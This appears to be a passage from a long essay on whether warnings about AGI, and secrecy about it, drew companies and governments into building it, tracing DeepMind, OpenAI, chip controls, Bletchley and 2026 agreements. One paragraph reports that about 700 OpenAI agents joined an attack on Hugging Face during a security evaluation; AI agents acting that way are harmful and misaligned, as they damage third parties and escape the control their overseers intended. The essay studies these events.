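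Bostrom, the philosopher who classified information hazards, considered telling governments about AI and leaned slightly towards it. He also described an alternative in which developers disclose information only to audiences they expect to be constructive. He took no side between technocrats, who might favour this because they remember the European controversy over genetically modified crops, and believers in direct democracy, who would say that programmers and officials have no right to settle such questions alone.

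Bostrom's paper makes one comparison with biosecurity, in an endnote about the dispute over making bird flu more transmissible, but the comparison doesn't support secrecy. He was arguing that outsiders may judge safety better than the people building a system, since it is easier to fool oneself about safety than about performance. He suggested that the disagreement between the flu researchers who wanted to continue and the epidemiologists who questioned the work might be an example. In another endnote he warned that most groups consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are, which makes it easy to rationalise excluding outsiders.

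### Did Seth Baum say that warnings advertise AI?

People sometimes associate Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, with the idea that warnings about AI might advertise it as a source of power. In the online debate about information hazards, one participant wrote that public discussion of superintelligent AI might promote it as a tool for global domination. He said Baum had recognised this problem in an article, but he couldn't find the link.

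The attribution is therefore weak. In his summary of *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, Baum (2017) makes the broader argument that attempts to make AI developers behave better can backfire. He compares them with a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag, which some people think would lead to more burning by making it a form of protest. He recommends studying how AI researchers think, choosing messengers they respect and framing messages so that beneficial AI appeals to them.

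Baum's advice is aimed at AI developers rather than governments. A person who accepts it will think harder about what to say, but it doesn't call for silence. The participant who cited Baum also rejected silence. He thought that without public discussion, hardly anyone would have worked on making AI safe, and a good outcome would have been unlikely.

### Withholding technical results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California was the first well-known AI safety organisation to make secrecy its default. Nate Soares, its executive director, announced in November 2018 that most of its new results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety. He gave two main reasons. First, research meant to clarify how to build safe AI might, unpredictably, also show people how to build more capable AI. Second, researchers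 who had to consider the consequences of publishing each idea might start censoring their own thoughts.

Biologists had faced both problems, but MIRI's solution was more sweeping. MIRI required a reason to publish, whereas a journal with a dual-use policy publishes a paper unless someone finds a reason not to. Outsiders could not judge the benefits. In late 2020 MIRI said the main line of research behind the policy had largely failed. This suggests that most of what it withheld would not have helped a rival much, though nobody outside MIRI can check.

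MIRI wanted the world to take AGI seriously but to learn as little as possible about how to build it. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published an essay in October 2017 arguing that people should not wait for an unmistakable sign that AGI was close before working on its dangers.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, attracted much more attention. In February 2019 OpenAI released a version less than a tenth the size of the largest one and said it was holding back the rest for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months so that it could watch for harm after each release.

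When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it wrote that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated how to publish work that people could misuse. It hoped that its experiment in withholding the full model, then the most famous case of restraint in AI publishing, would help AI researchers hold a similar debate.

Many newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In August two graduate students released their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Delaying the release probably did little harm, but it made GPT-2 famous and could not have kept the model from a determined group for long.

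In the same announcement, OpenAI said that governments should consider doing more to monitor the effects of AI and measure its progress. OpenAI was withholding a program from the public while asking governments to pay closer attention to AI, which is close to the opposite of discretion about AGI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI helped to write, had similarly recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers learn from fields with more experience of dual-use research.

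In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether lessons from other fields apply to AI. The paper compares how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. How much it helps defenders also depends on how many people will look for a remedy, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

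Fields have different norms because the answers to these questions differ. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a company can send a fix to every user within days. If a biologist publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, a vaccine may take years to develop, and then somebody must manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Publishing a nuclear weapon design does almost nothing to help defenders.

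Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security, and that openness would probably improve security less in AI. A program that imitates a person's writing, for example, exploits readers' habits of trust, which no software update can fix. Their analysis allows for borrowing from biosecurity only where the two fields are similar in these respects. They considered only research that someone might misuse, so their analysis doesn't settle whether to tell a government that AGI would be powerful.

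By 2023 borrowing from other fields had become systematic. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology to find rules for AI companies. Biology had advisory boards and companies that screen customers who order DNA. Cybersecurity had private disclosure of flaws and a colour code, from white to red, that shows how widely a recipient may share information. Nuclear policy had American laws that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and a treaty that gave states without nuclear weapons access to nuclear energy technology if they agreed not to seek the weapons.

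Wasil and colleagues concluded that AI companies should set up boards to review catastrophic risks, fill in a questionnaire before publishing a finding or sharing a model, and store findings in private repositories that record the date of each one. They also repeated the biosecurity argument that publication can't be undone.

Some of biology's history became more favorable when people working on AGI retold it. Wasil and colleagues present the new botulinum toxin as a case of responsible restraint, in which its discoverers left out the genetic sequence but shared it with colleagues so that an antitoxin could be developed quickly. But withholding the sequence delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked.

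They also mention an AI company, the London start-up Conjecture, that sorts its information into secret, private and public, and shares it only with staff who need it. Conjecture published these rules in 2022 as its "infohazard policy", so Bostrom's term was by then in use at an AI company. Yet Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, went on to campaign publicly for governments to restrict AGI, and Akash Wasil spent part of 2023 explaining AI risks to congressional staff in Washington. They evidently saw no contradiction in keeping methods secret while telling officials why those methods mattered.

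The two kinds of restraint are close on one point, the harm that hype can do. Wasil and colleagues count hype as a possible harm of publication, alongside misuse. They say that the publicity around GPT-3, OpenAI's next text program, probably helped similar programs to spread, and that ChatGPT appears to have sped up the field. On this view, a demonstration can do damage by making people want the technology, even if they learn nothing from it about how to build it. Discretion about AGI applies the same reasoning to what people say about the technology.

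### Testimony about keeping quiet towards governments

The clearest first-hand statement comes from a writer on an AI safety forum who had been mildly against talking to governments about AGI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The writer feared that officials who became interested would invest in the technology and bring it closer. That fear covers the middle steps of the case for discretion, that talk would persuade governments and that persuaded governments would build AGI. The writer did not mention a biological precedent or name a source for the idea.

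It is one person's recollection of a mild opinion they had since abandoned. But the writer had no obvious reason to invent it, and it matches what Tomasik's friend told him about a decade earlier. Two such accounts show that the worry existed, but not how many people held it or how often it stopped someone from contacting an official.

While the Future of Humanity Institute was still operating, a contributor to another online discussion reported hearing from an unnamed source that people were discussing AGI strategy and policy in private to a considerable extent. Some of this discussion was private only because it took a long time to turn into a paper or book, and some because participants worried about information hazards and about the unilateralist's curse in deciding whether to disclose them. The contributor then obtained a small sample of the private documents and thought it at least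 somewhat representative.

This is the best evidence that Bostrom's concepts shaped what people in AI policy were willing to publish. But it is a second-hand account of their motives, and it doesn't show that any of the documents proposed keeping governments uninformed. Strategists might just as well have been hiding an assessment of particular companies, or a plan that would fail if rivals read it.

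The sample did show a drawback. Its writers all seemed to assume that a reasonable amount of safety research could produce an AGI that was both safe and competitive, and that the main problem was therefore to stop developers from skimping on that research. Many technical researchers had come to doubt that any realistic effort could achieve this. If they were right, the world would need a far more ambitious solution, an agreement to limit or halt development. The contributor worried that the two groups had not noticed how much they disagreed. One reply confirmed this impression, at least for governance researchers who had little to do with technical work.

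Open debate might have exposed the gap earlier, much as critics in biosecurity say that secrecy lets errors persist there. The contributor thought secrecy was only part of the cause. Technical researchers often didn't consider it their job to publicise how hard the problem was, and some who had lost faith in their own organisation's approach had said so only in private. The contributor proposed a private forum where the two groups could talk more frankly, without involving governments or the public.

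Researchers may also stay silent towards officials simply because they don't yet know what they want a government to do. Carrick Flynn, who worked with Bostrom and Dafoe, wrote in 2017 that the field still had to untangle its basic questions before it could put many people to work on policy. Researchers in that position may reasonably put off meeting officials, whether or not they fear what a government would do with the information.

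### Nuclear history, fear of a race and fear of seeming eccentric

Biosecurity and AGI work both seem to have taken their information-hazard terms from Bostrom, who was already writing about AI when he devised them. The dates make it unlikely that early advocates of discretion about AGI were copying biologists. Tomasik's essay and the race model both appeared in 2013, when the Future of Humanity Institute had no dedicated biosecurity team. The best-known accounts of biosecurity's own norm, by Lewis and colleagues and by Crawford and colleagues, came out in 2018 and 2019. Bostrom's 2011 paper did use a biological case to explain attention hazards, so biology contributed something from the start.

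The two norms also differ on whether to tell government. Biosecurity specialists who keep a threat out of the newspapers usually want the relevant officials to know about it. In the online debate, a researcher on biological risk who argued at length for caution recommended first telling a few key people, including parts of government. People who practice discretion about AGI see government itself as the dangerous audience. If they had simply copied biosecurity's rules, they would have briefed officials privately.

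Nuclear history was at least as familiar to people in AI. Many of Bostrom's own examples are about nuclear weapons. In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by the researcher Katja Grace on earlier attempts to deal with a dangerous technology in advance, one about Szilard and the other about the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. MIRI had therefore looked at both physics and biology before it adopted secrecy by default. Neither case is a model for discretion, since Szilard took his warning to Roosevelt and the biologists at Asilomar invited journalists.

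The atomic bomb did give people an example of what a government does when it learns that a decisive weapon is possible. Anyone who knows the story of the Manhattan Project can easily imagine a second one for AGI. Tomasik's friend worried about an arms race, and the forum writer expected governments to invest and bring AGI closer. The race model expressed this fear mathematically. Of the suggested origins, only this one explains why governments in particular should not hear the warning, and it is the reason the witnesses gave.

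Fear of seeming eccentric must have had some influence, though it is harder to document because people rarely admit to it. Before 2022, predictions that machines would take over the world sounded like science fiction to most officials and many AI researchers, and a young policy specialist who made them risked not being taken seriously on anything else. One person who replied to the account of private documents listed the importance of career capital and credibility among the main points of disagreement, and was content for a good share of governance researchers to work on less extreme proposals, partly to build credibility.

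Grace gave more evidence in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She described a reluctance among people worried about AI even to consider slowing it down. Some of the reasons she discussed were social, such as not wanting to antagonise the researchers building it, and others were practical, such as the belief that nobody could coordinate a slowdown.

The worry about reputation also passed between the two fields, and at least one person in biosecurity learned from AI what to avoid. The cautious biosecurity researcher cited AI safety, along with cryonics and genetically modified crops, as an example of how clumsy public communication can damage a cause.

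These motives are difficult to separate because they led to the same behaviour. A researcher who feared ridicule, had no proposal ready and doubted that officials would listen had several reasons to keep quiet, and "information hazard" was the most flattering of them. Bostrom's warning about rationalisation applies here. A partial test is whether people spoke up once ridicule became less likely. Those who had been silent only out of embarrassment should have done so, while those who feared a race should have stayed quiet unless it had already begun.

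ChatGPT changed both conditions by making AGI a respectable subject and starting an obvious race between companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and for governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree to pause. In January 2024 MIRI said it would focus on informing policymakers and the public.

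The forum writer had also changed sides, and gave the race as the reason. The writer now thought that talking to governments was one of the best remaining ways to avoid a catastrophe, and planned to tell officials in advance about drastic measures. These included Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down the largest training runs everywhere and enforce the ban with air strikes if necessary. The writer reasoned that officials might find the idea ridiculous at first, but would accept it sooner in a crisis if they had already heard it.

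## Have warnings about AGI drawn companies and states to build it?

No government document has surfaced in which an official says that AGI had gone unnoticed until safety researchers warned about it. The nearest counterpart to al-Zawahiri's message is a February 2023 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with drawing people like himself to AGI. Yudkowsky has warned about AGI for two decades. Emails, interviews and sworn testimony from founders of AI companies show that fear of AGI helped to create several of the companies now building it. Governments heard the same fears for years without acting on them, and when they did act, it was mostly in response to a product or a rival.

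### DeepMind's first investor

DeepMind began in London in 2010, when AGI was so unfashionable that its founders could hardly find anyone to fund it. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg took him to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, also says that Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became the company's first major investor.

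Mallaby left Yudkowsky out when he told the story at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. In this version, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, caught his interest with a remark about bishops and knights in chess, and made his pitch at Thiel's house the next day. The two versions are compatible, since Hassabis would still have had to persuade Thiel to invest after an introduction. Mallaby also said Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody else was "crazy enough" to back an AI company more than a decade away from its first product.

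Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became MIRI, ran the conference, and Thiel was one of its main donors. But there is little sign that a warning persuaded any of the people involved to build AGI. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens. Legg was already committed to AGI, and said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest danger of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. According to *Book review*, a second essay on Mallaby's biography, Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. People worried about AGI did help in practical ways, by supplying a meeting place and an introduction, whereas American officials never gave al-Qaeda that kind of help.

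A warning did help recruit Elon Musk. About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis had lunch with Musk at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was speechless because he had never thought of this, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Mallaby writes that Musk fell silent and then said he wanted to do AI too.

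This is the clearest known case of someone hearing about the danger of AGI and responding by wanting a share in it. However, the warning came from a founder who needed money, and it was also a sales pitch, because a machine that could pursue humanity to another planet would be extraordinarily powerful.

*Book Review* adds that Musk boasted of his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and so brought DeepMind to Google's attention. Metz and colleagues say more simply that Page was interested because he had seen DeepMind's program playing Atari games. Google bought the company in early 2014 for about $650 million and accepted the founders' conditions that it ban military use and set up an independent board to oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so the founders' fears helped decide who bought DeepMind. The board met in August 2015, but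 *Book Review* reports that no such committee exists today and that Google now sells military technology to the government.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had decided almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman went on to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit. A month later he proposed that the group should aim to create the first general AI and make safety "a first-class requirement".

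Altman knew the warnings. In February 2015 he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts of the post. Musk had publicly recommended the same book the year before. Both men believed AGI would be extremely powerful and dangerous, but concluded that they should build it before Google did.

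Musk explains OpenAI's origin differently. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. The dates make this hard to accept as the whole story. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, two months after Altman's email. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013, two years before the lab was founded. In either case, the insult may have made Musk more willing to fund the project, but Altman proposed it.

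Musk had motives other than fear. Mallaby says that Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and failed, partly because he had no serious computing power, and that he wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he complained that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI. In an email quoted by Transformer, he wrote that he feared DeepMind would win with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told him that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship, and that the control he was demanding over OpenAI could make him the dictator.

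The emails share a weakness with al-Zawahiri's message. Altman was trying to win over a rich man he knew was afraid of AI, so he had a reason to present the project as a response to that fear. The trial didn't establish anyone's motives either. AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether the founders had betrayed their mission.

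Fear mattered less once OpenAI needed large sums of money. Musk left in February 2018, and that December he told his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". Microsoft supplied the first billion in 2019. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that most people at Microsoft had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google. Bill Gates, who still advised Microsoft's executives, doubted that language models could work until August 2022, when OpenAI took GPT-4 to his house and it answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on an advanced biology test.

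Worry about AI later led to at least one more major company. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI researchers disliked the commercial direction the Microsoft deal represented, tried to have Altman removed, and left when they failed. About 15 of them founded Anthropic in 2021, planning to build AI under much tighter controls. Within two years, Anthropic had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause and founded an AI company, xAI, the same month.

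### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In a post of 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, whereas Altman was publicly needling Yudkowsky, who had criticised him and his peers two months earlier. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an unsigned article, suggests that the post could be read as trolling, especially since Altman added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, presents the joke as Altman's actual view, writing that Altman thinks Yudkowsky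 deserves a Nobel Prize.

The claim about DeepMind is true, since other sources confirm the introduction to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to judge. Altman was describing his own decision, and his blog shows that he took MIRI's concerns seriously in 2015, but his email proposing the lab to Musk mentions Google but not Yudkowsky. The comparison with everyone else is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky didn't contribute to the 2012 work in which Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed how well neural networks could recognise images, or to the transformer, the design that researchers at Google later invented and on which ChatGPT depends.

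The largest companies would probably have built powerful AI in time even without the warnings, because they wanted AI researchers for ordinary commercial reasons. After the 2012 result, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other to hire Hinton and his students, and Google won with $44 million. Without the warnings, companies might have been slower to spend heavily on language models, and perhaps would not have made AGI their stated aim. The warnings probably brought AGI closer by an unknown number of years.

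Warnings about AGI also changed who was building it. One contributor to an AI safety forum thought this was a clear gain, because AGI might otherwise have come from a financial firm or from a technology company with no interest in the danger. This argument was stronger when DeepMind and OpenAI were less commercial. Any gain also has to be weighed against the harm from competition, because each founder who decided that the existing builders couldn't be trusted gave them another rival.

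### The White House sets the concern aside

Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). If he did, the warning reached the US government before OpenAI existed. In October 2016, the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described how machines might improve themselves until they escaped human control and cited work from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The council agreed with what it took to be the expert consensus, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy".

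Recent progress and the uses of ordinary AI had prompted the report, and its recommendations were mostly about those. Other officials were similarly calm, or contemptuous. In January 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, told the Department of Defense that claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed". Hillary Clinton, however, wrote in her memoir of the 2016 campaign that every visit to Silicon Valley had left her more alarmed about AI, and that perhaps she should have talked about it. Musk warned a meeting of US governors about AI in July 2017. None of these officials is known to have responded to the warnings by proposing that the government build AGI.

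This is some evidence against the second premise of the case for discretion, that talk can bring governments to believe in AGI's power. Officials heard the claim from a famous industrialist, a bestselling book and their own advisers, and did not act on it. A writer on the EA Forum later found it strange that companies could openly say they were building AGI and get no more attention from governments than any other promising business. Most readers who replied on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, thought AGI was unrealistic, and officials may have thought so too.

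Ignoring the warning may also have done harm. Musk testified that he focused more intently on AI after his meetings with Obama and Google failed to deal with the risks, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. This account flatters him by presenting OpenAI as a last resort. But if it is even partly true, a serious government response to the warning might have given him less reason to start a rival to Google.

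### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese board game Go. Metz and colleagues report that 200 million people watched and that most researchers had expected such a machine to take another ten years. In May 2017 a newer version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen. Two months later China's government published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

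The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government compared AlphaGo's victory over Lee to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The plan itself gives another reason, which is that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for national strength and security, and China had to take the initiative. Analysts at the time noted that Chinese officials had closely studied the Obama administration's reports. The administration had dismissed the danger of superintelligence, so if its reports influenced Beijing, they did so by showing that Washington valued AI.

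The plan calls for laws, ethical rules and safety supervision, but the prospect of superintelligence prompted neither the plan nor that year's best-known boast, Vladimir Putin's statement to Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A head of state could evidently conclude that AI would bring decisive power without help from people who were worried about AGI. Russia did not become a leading developer of AI as a result.

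### The chip controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It said China was using such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It did not mention AGI. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including computing.

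Concern about AGI may still have influenced the policy. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, held senior technology posts in the White House in 2021 and 2022. Analysts at a Georgetown University research centre he had earlier founded with money from Open Philanthropy recommended controls on chip-making equipment. This is the most plausible way that people worried about AGI could have affected a government's behaviour before ChatGPT. But officials had ample military reasons for the controls, and the United States had been restricting sales to Chinese technology companies since the first Trump administration.

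The controls were much harder for Beijing to ignore than a philosopher's book. The United States was giving up billions of dollars in sales to keep these chips from China, which implied that it thought them very valuable. China already had its 2017 plan and a costly programme to make its own chips, so the controls can't have started its interest, but they gave it a stronger reason to do without American suppliers.

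### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the chip controls, and governments soon began to discuss general AI in their own documents. In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to both the development and the risks of general AI, using a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The same month Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce to build national capability in the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

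Safety warnings then changed the British project. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the three executives that month and in June announced a summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay calling for a slower race to what he called God-like AI. By November the taskforce had become an institute for testing other people's models.

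The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two days before the summit opened, President Biden had ordered companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls this the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the most advanced AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

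Safety warnings contributed more to the Bletchley summit than to any other event in this record, and the summit is poor evidence for the third premise of the case for discretion, that governments which believe in AGI will race to build it. Britain started with a project that was partly about building AI and turned it into one about testing it. However, Britain also spent several hundred million pounds on computers for AI research, and it couldn't easily have challenged American companies whatever it believed. A country with a better chance of winning might respond differently. ChatGPT also contributed to the summit, since officials had ignored very similar warnings until they could try it themselves.

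### A congressional commission's Manhattan Project

The United States had a much better chance. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission also recommended long-term contracts for AI companies and a high priority for AI in defence procurement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the proposed program as a sign that the government may want more control over AI as it learns how AI could affect security.

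The proposal comes closest to what Tomasik's friend had feared, but the commission gave competition with China as its reason. Jacob Helberg, a commission member and adviser to the head of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries which move first in periods of technological change can shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out soon afterwards that the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was in such a race.

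Leopold Aschenbrenner is the most likely link between the proposal and the safety movement. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, and his widely read essay of June 2024 predicted that the US government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would be dangerous and that the United States had to reach it before China. The commission made its recommendation five months after the essay. Nobody on it seems to have credited him publicly, and the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for any American who wants a large technical programme; Altman had used it in 2015. Aschenbrenner's case still shows how easily a warning about AGI can become an argument for building it, whether or not he influenced the commission.

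AI companies had been making a similar argument to officials. In a post that defended its founding and published more of the early emails, OpenAI said it was critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. Companies that say this may believe it, but they also stand to gain chips, electricity and lighter regulation.

Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools, government data and the Department of Energy's computers, and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The order describes a race for technological dominance but doesn't make building AGI a goal.

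### DeepSeek and *Superintelligence Strategy*

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best and that anyone could download. On 27 January the chip-maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Chinese advisers had earlier described AlphaGo as China's Sputnik moment.

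Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his aim is AGI and that his motive is mostly curiosity. He had made his money in a hedge fund and didn't need a government to suggest the project. China's premier, Li Qiang, invited him to a meeting on the day R1 came out, so the government had noticed the company by then. As with AlphaGo, officials were reacting to a working system. Later results have drawn similar reactions. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter from July 2026, describes a headline that China had erased America's lead, which appeared after the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding benchmark, although the best American models still led on broader measures.

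Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 and addressed it to governments. Hendrycks runs the organisation behind the one-sentence statement of 2023, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran a company that prepared data for AI developers. They told states that superintelligence could give its owner dominance over all others, which is the claim that advocates of discretion would withhold. They also said that a Manhattan Project to build it would fail because rivals would see the danger and sabotage the project, perhaps by attacking its data centres. They thought this threat could deter states from racing, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack.

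This warning described AGI's power to officials but also gave them a reason not to seize it. No government has openly adopted the strategy, and there is no sign that it drew one into the race. Three months later, Wang left to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Like Musk, he had warned about a race and then joined it through a company.

### The accord and the dialogue of September 2026

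By late 2026 the United States government was using the word "superintelligence". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

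An accident had come first, during a security evaluation in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on it in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A channel for incidents and a promise of outside audits look like responses to these events.

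Warnings therefore probably contributed to both agreements, but they came from the heads of the companies, who could point to a recent accident. The governments responded with talks and supervision, although Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, so neither agreement commits the United States to slow down. In October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Clayton could use the force to check on American companies or to keep them ahead of China.

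### What moved governments

Companies and states acted mostly in response to products and rivals. China's plan followed AlphaGo and American policy, the United States cited the Chinese military to justify its chip controls, and the 2024 commission said China was racing to build AGI but could barely document it. Safety warnings were the main stated reason for action only at Bletchley, though they also contributed to the 2026 agreements. In both cases governments mostly chose oversight, but neither case required a government to give up much.

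Officials also hear from companies far more often than from people who warn about AGI. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior European Commission staff and outsiders in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. An advocate who searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI found that almost none discussed existential risk. These figures don't cover private conversations in Washington or Beijing, where one trusted adviser can have more influence than many lobbyists. Still, they make it unlikely that most officials got their beliefs mainly from safety researchers.

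Official documents are limited evidence of motive. An official who was privately impressed by the idea of superintelligence would still have written about the Chinese military in 2022, because colleagues would have taken that more seriously. The warnings of 2023 and 2026 are also hard to distinguish from promotion, since some of the same executives were warning about AI, selling it and asking governments for help.

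The warnings' larger effect on governments was probably indirect. DeepMind got its first major investor through Yudkowsky, and its program then impressed the Chinese government. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly out of fear, and its release of ChatGPT led ministers everywhere to discuss general AI. Other companies might have produced similar systems later, so the warnings don't deserve all the credit or blame for these developments. But keeping the warnings from governments would not have prevented them, because the conversations that contributed to them were with founders and investors.

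## Where does the comparison with biosecurity hold for states and AGI, and where does it fail?

Much of biosecurity's case for silence doesn't apply when the listener is a government instead of a terrorist. A government has its own analysts, can regulate AGI as well as build it, and already hears about AGI from the companies that want to sell it. But one part of the case is stronger for states, because they fear falling behind each other in a way that terrorist groups don't. The way people talk about AGI can therefore still do harm after the idea is no longer secret.

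### Who is listening

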